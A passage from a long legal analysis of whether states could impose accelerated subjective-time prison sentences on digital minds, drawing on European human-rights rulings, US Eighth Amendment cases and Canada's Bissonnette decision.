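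The judges did not object to life imprisonment itself. A state may hold a murderer until he dies if he remains dangerous. But it needs a legitimate reason to keep holding him, such as punishment, deterrence, public protection or rehabilitation, and the balance between these can shift during a long sentence. At some point the state must review whether the prisoner has changed so much that no legitimate reason remains. The judges left the date to each country, but noted clear support in national and international law for a first review within 25 years of the sentence, followed by regular reviews. The prisoner must also know from the start what he has to do to be considered for release, and when. If the law provides no review, the sentence violates his rights from the day a court imposes it.

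*Murray v. the Netherlands* (2016) concerned a mentally ill man serving a life sentence, whom the authorities pardoned only after he was diagnosed with terminal cancer. He had not received the treatment he needed, so a review of his progress could hardly have succeeded. The judges held that a review must actually assess the relevant information, with procedural safeguards and access to a court. In *Hutchinson v. the United Kingdom* (2017), they accepted whole life orders after all, because British courts had by then clarified that the minister's power to release extended to prisoners who had reformed. A prisoner could ask for a review at any time, and a court could examine a refusal and order his release.

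These rulings are about life sentences, and Roache's upload has a fixed term, so a lawyer would be asking the judges to extend the rule. A state could fairly object that an emulation that didn't age could expect to reach the end of its 1,000 years, which is more than a whole-life prisoner can hope for. But the judges have already decided that a distant date is not enough. In 2011 they accepted a 40-year wait for a Hungarian prisoner who would have been 75 at the end of it, and in 2016 they explicitly abandoned that approach. The reason for requiring a review also applies to fixed terms, since a prisoner can reform as easily 40 years into a 1,000-year sentence as 40 years into a life sentence.

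### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

Hungary still made prisoners with whole life sentences wait 40 years for a guaranteed review. The European judges found a violation in March 2025 and again in April 2026, when they decided *Éberling and Others v. Hungary* by six votes to one. The dissenting judge, Stéphane Pisani, objected that the court had counted the years inconsistently. It had accepted a French law that allowed a review after 30 years because those years included pretrial detention, so the prisoner waited 26 years after his sentence. In a Hungarian case, it had found that a similar wait of 26 years was a violation.

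A week after Éberling, in *F.B. and Others v. the Netherlands* (2026), the judges approved a Dutch system in which a minister considers a pardon after 28 years. That period starts when police take the suspect into custody, and for all seven applicants it ended within 25 years of the appeal court's sentence. In June, *Shynkovska and Others v. Ukraine* (2026) found a violation for life prisoners' detention up to 3 March 2023. Ukraine changed its law that year to let life prisoners apply for a shorter sentence after 15 years.

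The closest case to a dispute about how prison time is counted is *Antonov v. Estonia* (2026). Andrei Antonov had been in prison since 1994 and serving a life sentence since 1996. In 2021 a court gave him another year and three months for injuring a prisoner. Under Estonian law, the new conviction restarted the 25-year wait for a review of his life sentence, so his first review moved to 2046, fifty years after that sentence began. The government argued that Antonov was to blame for the delay, and two of the judges agreed that Estonia was entitled to postpone the review. The majority accepted that he had caused the delay but objected to the automatic rule, which added the same 25 years regardless of how minor the new crime was or how long the prisoner had already served.

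Estonia's Supreme Court reasoned that a life sentence never gets any shorter, so the count could begin again. The European judges considered how long the man would actually wait. A legislature that wrote whichever way of counting suited it into an accelerated sentence could expect similar scrutiny. But these cases all involved a choice between dates on the same calendar, so none of the rulings decides between clock time and subjective time.

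### When is a term grossly disproportionate?

A prison term can also violate the European Convention if it is far too severe for the crime, whether or not anyone reviews it. According to a summary on the legal database BAILII, the judges in Vinter's case agreed that a "grossly disproportionate" sentence would violate the Convention, but said this would happen only on "rare and unique occasions". The three murderers had not argued that their sentences were grossly disproportionate, so the case gives little idea of how disproportionate a sentence must be to violate the Convention.

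The human lifespan limits a life sentence. A murderer who goes to prison at 20 and dies there at 85 has served 65 years, so when the judges accepted life sentences, they were accepting terms of roughly that length. A term of 1,000 years is about 15 times as long. This is a respectable reply to a state that argues 1,000 years for a murder cannot be grossly disproportionate if life is not, but relying on it alone would be risky because the threshold is so high. Canada's Supreme Court has considered terms longer than a human life more directly, in a ruling on stacked murder sentences.

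### Which clock should the limits use?

The choice of clock makes an enormous difference at a speed-up factor of one million.

| Limit | If subjective time counts, the limit arrives after | If clock time counts, the prisoner first lives through |
|---|---|---|
| Daily visit from health staff during isolation | 0.09 seconds | about 2,700 years |
| 15 days of solitary confinement | about 1.3 seconds | about 41,000 years |
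| First review of a life sentence, at 25 years | about 13 minutes | 25 million years |

The ordinary meaning of the words favors clock time, since a day is normally a calendar day, and courts like limits that anybody can check. Rule 7 of the Mandela Rules also requires a prison to record the day and hour of each admission and release. Its drafters were certainly not thinking of minds run on processors, but they were not rejecting subjective time, because clock time and subjective time were the same for every prisoner they knew of. The choice between the two measures should depend on which one serves the purpose of each rule.

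For isolation, the limit should fairly clearly be counted in subjective time. Méndez chose 15 days because of what isolation does to a mind, and any such effects on an emulation would occur in subjective time. If clock time were used, the rule would not cover even the 1,000-year sentence, which would take under nine hours, because solitary confinement means at least 22 hours of isolation in a day. A philosopher who shares Mogensen's view that pain should be measured by the clock might partly accept this result. But the damage that worried Méndez also includes changes in how a person thinks, and those depend on subjective time rather than clock time.

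The purposes of the 25-year review are more mixed. Rehabilitation depends on what the prisoner has thought and done, which favours counting subjective time. Whether the prisoner has been punished enough also favours it. Deterrence, public protection and the interests of victims concern people outside prison, who live in clock time. The criteria that the judges approved in the Dutch case include how a release would affect the victims and their relatives. If the 25 years were counted subjectively, a murdered child's grandparents could be at a hearing about the killer's reform 13 minutes after the sentence began. In Éberling, Pisani thought that letting prisoners challenge a life sentence on the day they receive it shows a lack of compassion for victims, and a hearing after 13 minutes would come close to that.

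That would be awful for the grandparents, but it is a reason to run the prisoner more slowly, not to delay the review for 25 million subjective years. The state chose the speed, so if it wants the family to have time to grieve before the first hearing, it can run the sentence at a factor of 1.

The European judges' general test of severity also supports counting subjective time. To decide whether treatment is inhuman or degrading, they consider, among other things, "the duration of the treatment, its physical or mental effects". Even if duration meant clock time, they would still have to consider the mental effects of experiencing 1,000 years in prison.

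Subjective time cannot be the only measure, however. If a prison ran an emulation at half speed, a review due after 25 subjective years would come after 50 years on the clock, when the prisoner's parents would probably be dead. If the prison paused the emulation, the review would never come. The best rule is to count both subjective and clock time, and apply each limit as soon as either count reaches it. For a human prisoner, this gives the same result as today's law, and the state could not escape a limit by speeding up or slowing down an emulation.

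### What subjective counting would require

If subjective time counts, a prison has to provide the ordinary safeguards at the prisoner's speed. Human staff would find this close to impossible if the prisoner's mind ran a million times faster than theirs.

The UN General Assembly requires health workers to visit isolated prisoners every day. A digital mind serving 1,000 years at a million times normal speed would need about 365,000 visits, or nearly 12 a second. Prisoners must also be able to complain every day and get a reply without delay. If the prison director took an hour to reply, this prisoner would have waited 114 years.

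Family contact would be just as difficult. Rule 58 gives prisoners contact with family and friends at regular intervals, and Rule 43 forbids prisons from banning family contact as a punishment. One visit per month of the prisoner's time would mean a visit every 2.6 seconds of real time. The prison could slow the prisoner down for each visit, but 12,000 one-hour visits would take 500 days without a break. At eight visits a day they would take about four years, and the prisoner's family presumably could not spare that much time.

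Appeals would be too slow. Vinter applied to the European Court of Human Rights in December 2009 and won in July 2013, three years and seven months later. A 1,000-year sentence would have finished on the first day, and an emulation serving life at this speed would have waited about 3.6 million subjective years. Winning would not help much either. In Éberling, Antonov and Shynkovska, the court held that finding a violation was sufficient and awarded nothing for the suffering. It added that Antonov should not take the ruling as giving him a prospect of imminent release. An ordinary prisoner can at least use such a ruling to get an earlier review, but that is no help to a prisoner who has already served the whole sentence.

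A digital prisoner would therefore need to win their case before the sentence started. The rule in Vinter helps, because a prisoner can challenge a sentence with no review as soon as a court imposes it. The European Court of Human Rights can also tell a government to wait while it considers a case, if somebody faces an imminent risk of irreparable harm. An accelerated sentence would be an unusually strong candidate for such an order.

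Small administrative mistakes would become very serious. A prisoner released one second late would serve almost 12 extra days. An hour's delay would add 114 years, and a day's delay about 2,700 years. Rule 7 requires prisons to record the hour of release, but that would be far too imprecise, because one subjective hour would pass in 3.6 milliseconds. The prison would need a computer to end the sentence automatically and a second, independent system to check that it had done so.

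### Could the prison pause the sentence for each review?

The state could pause the prisoner whenever someone needed to examine a complaint, visit the cell or hold a hearing. If a paused mind feels nothing, the prisoner would experience no delay while officials worked. For some purposes, pausing would be better than anything a human prison can do. A program could watch for signs of a breakdown and stop the emulation at once, whereas a human prisoner in crisis has to wait for a psychiatrist to arrive.

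The prisoner has to take part in a hearing, so pausing the emulation would not be enough. In the system that the judges approved in the Dutch case, prisoners and their lawyers may attend court to argue that the prisoner has reformed. The prison would have to run the emulation at normal speed for the hearing and for the preparation with a lawyer, which is possible but would take weeks of calendar time.

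In fact, regular reviews would set a limit on how fast a long sentence could go. Let *T* be the number of subjective years between reviews, *s* the speed-up factor while the sentence is running, and *r* the number of clock years that each review takes. If the review itself doesn't count towards the sentence, then

effective speed-up factor = *T* ÷ (*T*/*s* + *r*)

However large *s* becomes, the effective speed-up cannot exceed *T* ÷ *r*. If reviews come every 25 subjective years and each takes six months, the limit is 50. A 1,000-year sentence would need 39 reviews before its end, which would take 19 and a half years. The rest of the sentence would take nine hours, and a faster computer would save only a few of them. Monthly family visits would bring the total to almost 21 years. If the state also isolated the prisoner, a ten-minute medical visit every subjective day would by itself limit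 the effective speed-up to 144.

A state that wanted to keep its nine-hour sentence would have a strong incentive to shorten the reviews. If each took one afternoon, all 39 could be finished in less than two months. But the assessors would have to judge 25 years of somebody's life in that afternoon, probably from a computer-written summary, and this hardly looks like the real assessment that Murray requires. They could not watch the full record instead, because at normal speed that would take 25 years.

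The reply is much stronger for short sentences. A mother who served ten subjective years in under four days would not reach a 25-year review. The prison could pause her for complaints and medical checks, slow her down for visits, and still return her to her son within weeks or months, depending on how thorough the checks and visits were. She would need other people to talk to at her own speed, and a court would have to decide any appeal before her sentence began. If the state met those conditions, the limits on isolation and review would not clearly rule out her sentence.

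The power to pause would also need limits. Officials who found a prisoner's complaint embarrassing could pause the emulation and investigate for ten years, and the prisoner would have no way to object. A court should therefore set a maximum length for each pause, measured in clock time, and someone outside the prison must be able to restart the prisoner or have the case heard when that time runs out.

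## Would it be a cruel and unusual punishment?

Unlike the UN's committees, a constitutional court can strike down a cruel punishment. In the United States, a digital prisoner's lawyer would rely on the Eighth Amendment, which forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". When the United States ratified the Convention against Torture, it accepted the Article 16 duty to prevent ill-treatment only as far as its own constitution already bans such treatment. An American prisoner who lost on constitutional grounds would therefore have little chance under Article 16.

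### From Titus Oates to the Eighth Amendment

The phrase "cruel and unusual" comes from the English Bill of Rights of 1689, and Parliament soon had to apply it. Titus Oates, an Anglican clergyman, had invented a Catholic plot to kill the king, and innocent people had died because of his evidence. Perjury did not carry the death penalty, so the court gave him two severe floggings, a large fine, life in prison, four appearances in the pillory every year and the loss of his priesthood. Oates petitioned Parliament for release. The Lords refused to help "so ill a man", but according to the law professor John Stinneford in the Heritage Foundation's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause*, most members of both houses agreed that the sentence broke the new ban, mainly because it was far harsher than any earlier punishment for perjury.

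None of these punishments was new to England, so the objection was to how much punishment Oates received for his crime. Virginia put the phrase in its Declaration of Rights in 1776, and the states ratified the Eighth Amendment in 1791. By then Americans were also worried about new kinds of cruelty. At the Massachusetts convention of 1788, Abraham Holmes warned that nothing prevented Congress from inventing "the most cruel and unheard-of punishments".

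A prisoner can argue that a method of punishment is cruel whatever the crime, or that a sentence is too long for the crime. A prisoner could make both arguments against the 1,000-year accelerated sentence.

### Chains and lost citizenship

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Weems v. United States* (1910) concerned an American official in the Philippines who had falsely recorded paying lighthouse workers wages of 208 and 408 pesos. A court there sentenced him to 15 years of *cadena temporal*, under which prisoners wore a chain from wrist to ankle, did "hard and painful labor" and could receive no help from outside. They lost their parental rights and control of their property for the whole term, and the authorities kept them under surveillance for the rest of their lives.

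The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law. It held that a punishment should be proportionate to the offence, and that the meaning of the ban on cruel and unusual punishment could widen as public opinion became more humane. The judges were applying the Philippine bill of rights, but they gave its words the same meaning as the Eighth Amendment. They treated the chains, the labour, the lost rights and the 15 years as one penalty, so it is unclear whether they would have upheld 15 years in an ordinary prison. A court that followed *Weems* could look at everything an accelerated sentence involved, including any isolation and the lack of family visits, and not just its speed.

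*Trop v. Dulles* (1958) is more useful to a prisoner without a body. Albert Trop, a private in the US Army, escaped from a military prison in Casablanca in 1944 and gave himself up within a day. When he applied for a passport years later, he learned that he had lost his citizenship because of his conviction for desertion. Four of the justices found this punishment cruel and unusual, although it involved no physical mistreatment, because it destroyed his legal and political status. They wrote that the Eighth Amendment takes its meaning from "evolving standards of decency". They accepted fines, imprisonment and execution as traditional penalties, but called any technique outside them "constitutionally suspect".

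Whether that remark covers an accelerated sentence depends on what counts as a technique. The state would say it was only using imprisonment, which is on the list. The prisoner would answer that no traditional prison could change the speed of anyone's thoughts. The prisoner's answer seems better, at least if the state scanned and uploaded the prisoner against their will, because that goes far beyond confinement.

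In later cases, judges tested "evolving standards" by counting the states that allowed a punishment and then adding their own judgement. If only one American state introduced accelerated sentences, their absence in the other 49 might be weak evidence of a consensus against them, because most of those legislatures might never have considered the idea. The count would be much stronger evidence once several of them had debated accelerated sentences and rejected them.

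Public opinion could also shift in favor of accelerated sentences. If a dozen states adopted them after a horrifying murder, a judge who relied on the number of states would have to treat this as evidence that the sentences were decent. Stinneford objects to the test on similar grounds, arguing that people in a moral panic tend to support extreme punishments and that a constitution should restrain them when they do.

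### Added terror, pain or disgrace

The U.S. Supreme Court took a different approach in *Bucklew v. Precythe* (2019), where five justices relied on how people understood the Eighth Amendment when it was adopted. Russell Bucklew, a murderer on death row in Missouri, had a disease that caused tumours in his head, neck and throat. He argued that during a lethal injection he would feel himself suffocating for up to four minutes. He asked to die by nitrogen gas instead, which no state had ever used for an execution.

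Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the Constitution does not guarantee a painless death. He cited the English jurist William Blackstone, who described old punishments, such as burning people alive, that added "terror, pain, or disgrace" to death. Gorsuch considered these methods cruel because they went far beyond what was needed to kill someone, and unusual because they had long fallen out of use. Hanging was often slow and painful too, but people accepted it because the pain was not its purpose.

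To show that a method of execution adds pain in this way, a prisoner must identify another method that the state could readily use and that would significantly reduce a substantial risk of severe pain, and must show that the state has no legitimate reason to refuse it. Bucklew lost on several grounds. He had not explained how Missouri would carry out a nitrogen execution, and the court thought the state could reasonably decline to be the first to try one. He also had no good evidence that nitrogen would shorten his suffering, because his expert had misremembered a study of horses.

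The court developed this test for executions and has not extended it to prison terms. If a judge applied it to an accelerated sentence, the result could depend on how the legislature had worded the penalty.

Suppose the law prescribed "nine hours in prison at a speed-up factor of one million". The speed-up would be the method of carrying out a nine-hour sentence, and it would cause nearly all the suffering. An alternative would be easy to find, since the prison could run the prisoner at normal speed. The prisoner would then experience nine hours in a cell instead of about 1,000 years.

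Now suppose the law prescribed "1,000 years in prison, served at a speed-up factor of one million". Slowing the prisoner to normal speed would not shorten this sentence for them, but it would keep them away from their family for 1,000 calendar years. The speed-up would therefore look like a kindness, although the prisoner would experience exactly the same thing under a law that prescribed about nine calendar hours at the same speed. A judge could hardly let the outcome depend on how the law was worded, and would have to ask whether 1,000 years was too long.

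Another difficulty with Gorsuch's account is that if "unusual" covers only punishments that people stopped using long ago, it can't cover one that nobody has ever used. When the court upheld the first death sentence by electrocution in 1890, it accepted that the method might be unusual because it was new, but did not consider it cruel. An amendment that banned only obsolete punishments would not address Holmes's fear that Congress would invent cruel new ones.

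The prisoner would have a harder case if the judge ordered only a prison term and the staff chose the speed. Under *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), a prisoner who complains about inhuman conditions must show that an official was at least reckless. That should not be difficult if an official deliberately ran the prisoner at a million times normal speed. It would be much harder if a software error caused the acceleration, even though the prisoner would have lived through the same centuries.

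### Three seconds or seven minutes

Alabama first executed a prisoner with nitrogen in January 2024, after telling the courts that it would cause unconsciousness within seconds. By October 2025, Alabama and Louisiana had killed seven people with it. Anthony Boyd, due to be the eighth, asked for a firing squad instead. The Supreme Court refused to stop the execution and gave no reasons. Sotomayor (2025) dissented in *Boyd v. Hamm*, joined by two other justices.

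Both sides' experts had agreed that a person breathing nitrogen suffers severe psychological pain until losing consciousness. The trial judge accepted that this usually took two minutes and had once taken four, and added that his conclusion would be the same at seven. A firing squad would take three to six seconds. But the judge reasoned that every condemned prisoner is distressed at the prospect of death, and that a firing squad would add physical pain. Sotomayor answered that conscious suffocation is an extra torment on top of that distress. She put the difference at up to 140-fold, which compares the longest time for nitrogen with the shortest for a firing squad:

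7 minutes = 420 seconds

420 ÷ 3 = 140

With the shortest time for nitrogen and the longest for a firing squad, the ratio would be 20.

Alabama executed Boyd that night. Witnesses counted more than 225 agonised breaths, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Alabama Execution Witnesses Report Violent Thrashing of Prisoner*. Their count does not show how long he was conscious, because the experts had also agreed that unconscious people can gasp.

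These cases give some support to measuring a digital prisoner's sentence by the time he experiences. A nitrogen execution takes about 20 minutes, yet both the trial judge and Sotomayor counted only the minutes in which the prisoner was conscious. Even the majority in *Bucklew* considered whether the prisoner would feel pain for significantly longer with one method than with the other. If conscious suffering is what counts, a court should not treat 1,000 years of it as nine hours. A state could correctly reply that these judges were still counting ordinary minutes. A dying man's mind does not run faster than the clock, so they had no reason to distinguish experienced time from clock time.

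The cases are much less encouraging about how much suffering the Constitution allows. Sotomayor's view won three of nine votes. The majority didn't explain its order, so the order doesn't establish that the length of suffering is irrelevant, but the trial judge had been willing to accept seven minutes of conscious suffocation.

### Cruel innovations

Sotomayor called nitrogen an "experimental method". Stinneford's *Experimental Punishments* (2019) offers a theory of how courts should judge such methods. He argues that in eighteenth-century law, "unusual" meant contrary to long usage. Lawyers of the time thought that a custom a free people had followed for generations was probably just, because otherwise they would have dropped it. A new punishment had no such record. In an abstract in the Legal History Blog post *Stinneford on the Original Meaning of Cruel* (2016), he argues that "cruel"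 meant unjustly harsh and described a punishment's effect rather than its motive. On his reading, the two words together ban punishments that are unjustly harsh by the standard of long practice.

The majority in *Bucklew* cited Stinneford's earlier work, but only for the point that "unusual" could describe something long out of use. His own reading also covers new punishments, so it fits an accelerated sentence much better. It would still allow a new punishment that was no harsher than the one it replaced.

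Stinneford thinks courts can easily compare sentences when a legislature has only lengthened one. A 1,000-year term is about 15 times the length of a long life sentence, so by that comparison the accelerated sentence is clearly a cruel innovation.

A state would prefer to call acceleration a new method, because new methods are harder to compare with old ones. Stinneford's solution is to see what happens as people use them. Over time, a society either accepts a punishment or abandons it, and its effects become clearer. His main example is solitary confinement. American reformers introduced it around the end of the eighteenth century as a humane replacement for public floggings. By the 1860s, prisons had largely given it up because it harmed prisoners. It returned in the 1980s in "supermax" prisons, and evidence of similar harm followed. Imprisonment also began as an experiment, but Americans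 have used it throughout the country for nearly two centuries.

This history weakens the argument that an accelerated sentence is acceptable because it is only imprisonment. Long-term solitary confinement is imprisonment too, and Stinneford judges it separately from the rest of the prison system. The history is also a reason for caution about the argument that acceleration is humane, since the people who built the first isolation cells believed they were being kind.

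But waiting to see what happens would be a terrible way to test accelerated sentences. Stinneford suggests that a punishment becomes "usual" only after a century or more of general use. At a speed-up factor of one million, a single computer running one prisoner after another could complete about 19 of the 1,000-year sentences in the first week and 100,000 in a century. Prisoners would suffer through all that subjective time while the public was still deciding whether to accept the punishment.

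A court that followed Stinneford would not have to wait that long. He accepts that some cruelty is clear from the start, for example if a legislature brought back the rack. He also describes two early Virginia cases about risk. In 1799 the state's highest court held that fining several defendants jointly was cruel and unusual, because one of them might have to pay for all the others or go to jail, and it ruled before this had happened. But in 1828 another Virginia court upheld a law that let a judge have someone flogged repeatedly over six months, with up to 39 strokes each time. The prisoner pointed out that daily floggings would kill him. The court replied that judges had to stay within customary limits, and that one who ignored them would face impeachment.

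An accelerated sentence looks more like the joint fine. Nobody knows what 1,000 years in prison would do to a mind, and judges have no customary limits on speed to follow. The risk would be far greater than in ordinary imprisonment, and on Stinneford's account that could be enough for a court to strike the sentence down before anyone served it.

A weakness of Stinneford's approach is that long usage is not very good evidence that a punishment is just. Flogging, for example, was used for centuries. But this objection applies mostly to the old punishments his test would allow, and it gives little support to a new one that is also much harsher.

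### How often does the court find a sentence too long?

Adult prisoners have rarely persuaded the Supreme Court that their sentences were too long. Apart from the death penalty, the main limits protect juveniles from life without parole, as *Excavating the Punishment Clause* (2025) points out. These are the leading cases:

| Case | Crime | Sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rummel v. Estelle*, 1980 | Obtaining $120.75 by false pretences, a third felony | Life, with parole possible | Upheld |
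| *Solem v. Helm*, 1983 | Writing a bad cheque for $100, a seventh felony | Life without parole | Struck down |
| *Harmelin v. Michigan*, 1991 | Possessing 672 grams of cocaine | Life without parole | Upheld |
| *Ewing v. California*, 2003 | Stealing three golf clubs, after earlier felonies | 25 years to life | Upheld |
| *Lockyer v. Andrade*, 2003 | Stealing nine videotapes in two thefts, after earlier crimes | 50 years to life | Left in place |
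| *Graham v. Florida*, 2010 | Armed burglary and attempted robbery at 16, then a breach of probation | Life without parole | Struck down |

Jerry Helm was the only adult in the table who won, by five votes to four. The court distinguished his case from *Rummel* mainly because William Rummel could hope for parole after about 12 years and Helm could not. It compared the seriousness of the crime with the harshness of the penalty, then looked at how the same state punished other crimes and how other states punished the same crime.

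*Harmelin* made that test much harder to pass. Two justices in the majority thought the Eighth Amendment did not require prison sentences to be proportionate. The other three, in an opinion by Justice Anthony Kennedy, thought it forbade only "grossly disproportionate" ones. They thought a court needed to compare a sentence with those for other crimes and in other states only in the rare case where it seemed grossly disproportionate to begin with. The court still followed Kennedy's approach in 2003, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Cruel and Unusual Punishment*.

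Leandro Andrade was 37 when he stole nine videotapes worth about $150, and he could not have applied for parole until he was 87. The Supreme Court ruled against him, but it decided only that California's courts had not applied the earlier cases unreasonably, because his case came under a federal law that protects state judgments unless they are unreasonable. Even so, a court that tolerated 50 years for stealing videotapes seems unlikely to reject a 1,000-year sentence for torturing a child to death because of its length alone.

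The state could argue more simply that American law allows the execution of murderers, and most people on death row would rather live, so a prison term of any length is a lesser punishment. This is a serious argument, but it would also allow the state to torture a murderer for decades if he preferred that to dying. *Bucklew* itself rules out adding pain to a lawful execution, so permission to execute someone does not include permission to do anything he would choose over death.

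The prisoner could also use the reasoning in *Ewing* against the state. The court upheld Gary Ewing's sentence mainly because California wanted to deter repeat offenders and keep them away from the public. An accelerated sentence would do little for either aim, which leaves retribution as the justification. Kennedy wrote in *Harmelin* that the Constitution does not require any one theory of punishment, so a legislature may rely on retribution alone. But a judge would then have to compare the 1,000 years with what the offender deserved, without the practical reasons that supported Ewing's sentence.

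### Sentences of centuries

American courts already impose prison sentences too long for anyone to serve in full. In August 2013, an Ohio court sentenced Ariel Castro to life plus 1,000 years for kidnapping and raping three women he had held for about a decade. He killed himself a month later. In 1994, an Oklahoma jury gave Charles Scott Robinson 30,000 years for raping a small child, 5,000 years for each of six counts.

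Appeal courts seldom consider whether the combined length of consecutive sentences is too long, because they usually review each count separately. Morton Berger, a schoolteacher in Arizona, received 200 years for possessing 20 images of child sexual abuse. The minimum was ten years for each image, and state law required him to serve the terms one after another. Arizona's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2006, reasoning that ten years was not grossly disproportionate for one image and that the other consecutive terms did not make it so.

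Death limits the effect of reviewing a human prisoner's counts one at a time. Berger would die within the first few terms, so the rest add nothing to his punishment. If he could live through all of them, each count would add ten real years, and a court should have to judge the total, because reviewing each count separately would miss most of the punishment. Decisions that uphold terms of centuries are poor precedents for an accelerated sentence because the judges were deciding, in effect, whether someone could die in prison.

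A state could reply that if a court has sentenced a man to 1,000 years and no higher court has objected, making him serve them adds nothing to his sentence. This might persuade a judge who reads sentences very literally. But the US Constitution also bans laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. The Supreme Court's 1890 decision *In re Medley* applied that ban to a Colorado law that put condemned prisoners in solitary confinement for their last few weeks. If weeks of isolation were a significant extra punishment even for a man who was about to die, uploading a prisoner so that he could serve the other 950 years of his sentence would surely be one too.

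A sentence of life without parole would be worse than any of these terms. An emulation need not age, so it might never die. If the state ran it a million times faster than a brain, it would live through more than 2,700 years every day for as long as the computer kept working. Life without parole, which Ronald Harmelin received for possessing cocaine, would then be far harsher than the 1,000 years that Roache imagined for murder. Judges have accepted life sentences for people who will die within a few decades, but that doesn't justify imposing them on an emulation that could live far longer.

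In *Graham*, the Supreme Court held that a juvenile who has not killed anyone must have a meaningful opportunity for release. Lower courts then disagreed about whether this covered very long fixed terms. Bobby Bostic was sentenced to 241 years in Missouri for robberies he took part in at 16, and he would have been 112 before he could apply for parole. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case in 2018, and he left prison in 2022 only because Missouri had changed its law. An emulation serving the same sentence at a speed-up factor of one million would be free in a little over two hours. *Graham* was meant to give young people a chance to show that they had changed, and automatic release after 241 years gives them no such chance, though a state could claim that the certainty of release satisfied the ruling.

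### Canada and the 150-year parole ban

The Supreme Court of Canada has dealt more directly with prison terms longer than a human life. In January 2017, Alexandre Bissonnette murdered six people at the Great Mosque of Quebec City. First-degree murder in Canada carries an automatic life sentence, with no parole for 25 years. York University's *Parliament Must Leave Door Open for Offender Rehabilitation* (2022) explains that a 2011 law allowed judges to add these 25-year periods together for multiple murders. Bissonnette, who was 27 at the time of the murders, could have had to wait 150 years to be eligible for parole.

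In May 2022, in *R. v. Bissonnette*, all nine judges struck the law down. Law360 Canada's *SCC strikes down law which authorized life without parole* reports that Bissonnette can therefore apply for parole after 25 years. Section 12 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms bans "cruel and unusual treatment or punishment". The judges held that a punishment can violate this ban by being grossly disproportionate to the offence, or by being incompatible with human dignity whatever the offence. The Canadian legal blog Double Aspect (2022) describes the dignity question as logically prior, so a court considers it before looking at the crime. The stacked parole bans failed on the dignity ground, so it made no difference how terrible the murders were. A state defending a 1,000-year sentence for an equally terrible crime would have the same difficulty.

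Some of the reasoning depends on how long people live. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief*, the Chief Justice objected that the law allowed a parole ban longer than "the life expectancy of any human being". He called such a sentence "so absurd that it would bring the administration of justice into disrepute". That objection would not apply to an emulation that could live for 150 subjective years. At a speed-up factor of one million, it would reach its parole hearing after about 79 minutes of outside time.

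According to the Asper Centre's *R v Bissonnette*, the court also considered that prisoners die younger than other people, and so found even a 50-year parole ban too long. Some prisoners could survive such a ban, since an 18-year-old would be 68 when it ended. The judges therefore can't have been concerned only with sentences that are impossible to complete. They wanted offenders to have a realistic prospect of returning to society, because denying it treats them as incapable of change.

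This concern does not depend on a human lifespan, but it is hard to say what it implies for an accelerated sentence. An offender who served 1,000 subjective years would return to society the same day, while their friends and family were still alive. In that respect they would be better off than Bissonnette, who will be at least 52 when he is released. But without parole, nothing they did could shorten the sentence. They might also come out too damaged to live among other people, in which case release would not really return them to society.

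A Canadian court would probably strike down a 1,000-year sentence without parole for these reasons, though it would have to extend *Bissonnette* to do so. It would have less reason to object to acceleration itself. The judges in *Bissonnette* also listed corporal punishment, lobotomy and castration as punishments that are cruel by nature, and a prisoner could compare acceleration to lobotomy, since in both cases the state interferes with how a mind works. The comparison is weak if the emulation thinks the same way as before, only faster. A mother who chose to serve ten subjective years in four days would have little to gain from making this argument.

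A legislature can also override the ruling with the Charter's "notwithstanding clause", which lets it keep a law in force for five years at a time even though the law violates section 12. Two candidates for federal office said they would use the clause to restore the stacked parole bans, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Canadian Supreme Court rules on unconstitutionality of consecutive first-degree murder sentences*.

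## Could a state make such a sentence legal?

The answer depends on which sentence the state has in mind. Suppose a parliament passes an act for offenders who already live as digital minds, so that the state doesn't have to scan anybody by force. The act lets a court order one of three terms:

1. The short term is ten subjective years in a decent simulated prison, which the prisoner serves in a four-hour afternoon.
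2. The long term is 1,000 subjective years in the same prison at the same speed, with no review or early release.
3. The monotonous term is ten subjective years at that speed in a prison that the state has made as dull as possible, so that the years feel longer.

Ten years contain 87,660 hours, so fitting them into four hours takes a speed-up of about 21,900 times. At that speed, the long term would take 400 hours, or nearly 17 days. In the decent prison, the other inmates are conscious and run at the same speed. Prisoners have work, books and doctors, and the courts finish hearing appeals before a sentence starts. The prison slows prisoners down for family visits and pauses them while someone looks into a complaint, and none of that time counts towards the four hours. With a one-hour visit every subjective month, the "afternoon" would take at least five days.

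Prisoners serving the monotonous term have company too, since otherwise it would be solitary confinement. But they eat the same meal, do the same task and look at the same grey wall every day for ten years.

### Are these terms torture?

A court orders all three terms as punishment, so they meet Article 1's requirements of official involvement and purpose. The dispute would be about severity and intent.

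A ten-year sentence in a decent prison makes many people miserable, but international bodies do not call it torture for that reason. A digital mind that experienced those ten years in an afternoon would go through much the same misery and couldn't notice the speed, so it is hard to see why the acceleration would make the sentence torture.

Lawyers could dispute whether the long term would cause severe suffering, because each day of it is as tolerable as a day of the short term. A government lawyer could argue that tolerable days never add up to severe suffering, just as a thousand mild headaches don't add up to one operation without anaesthetic. The prisoner's lawyer could answer that the prisoner would know on the first morning that about 365,000 days remained, and that this knowledge could itself be severe mental suffering. The suffering is probably severe enough, though a judge who shared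 Sandberg's view of how well people adapt might disagree. Intent would depend partly on what the legislators had said. If they had said they chose 1,000 years because thirty seemed too kind, that would be evidence that they meant the offender to suffer.

Intent is easy to show for the monotonous term, since the only purpose of the dullness is to make the years worse. Severity is harder to show, because nobody knows how much longer boredom can make ten years feel. The prisoner might even remember the term as short, since identical days leave few distinct memories. But the state could hardly use this in its defence, because it would be arguing that its own punishment didn't work.

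The nearest precedent is Ireland's case against Britain over five interrogation techniques used in the early 1970s: wall-standing, hooding, noise, sleep deprivation and restricted diets. Malcolm Evans, a law professor, describes the case in a paper for the Association for the Prevention of Torture. The European Commission of Human Rights considered the techniques torture, but the European Court of Human Rights found them only inhuman and degrading. Grey walls and dull food are much milder than hooding, although the prisoner would live with them for ten years.

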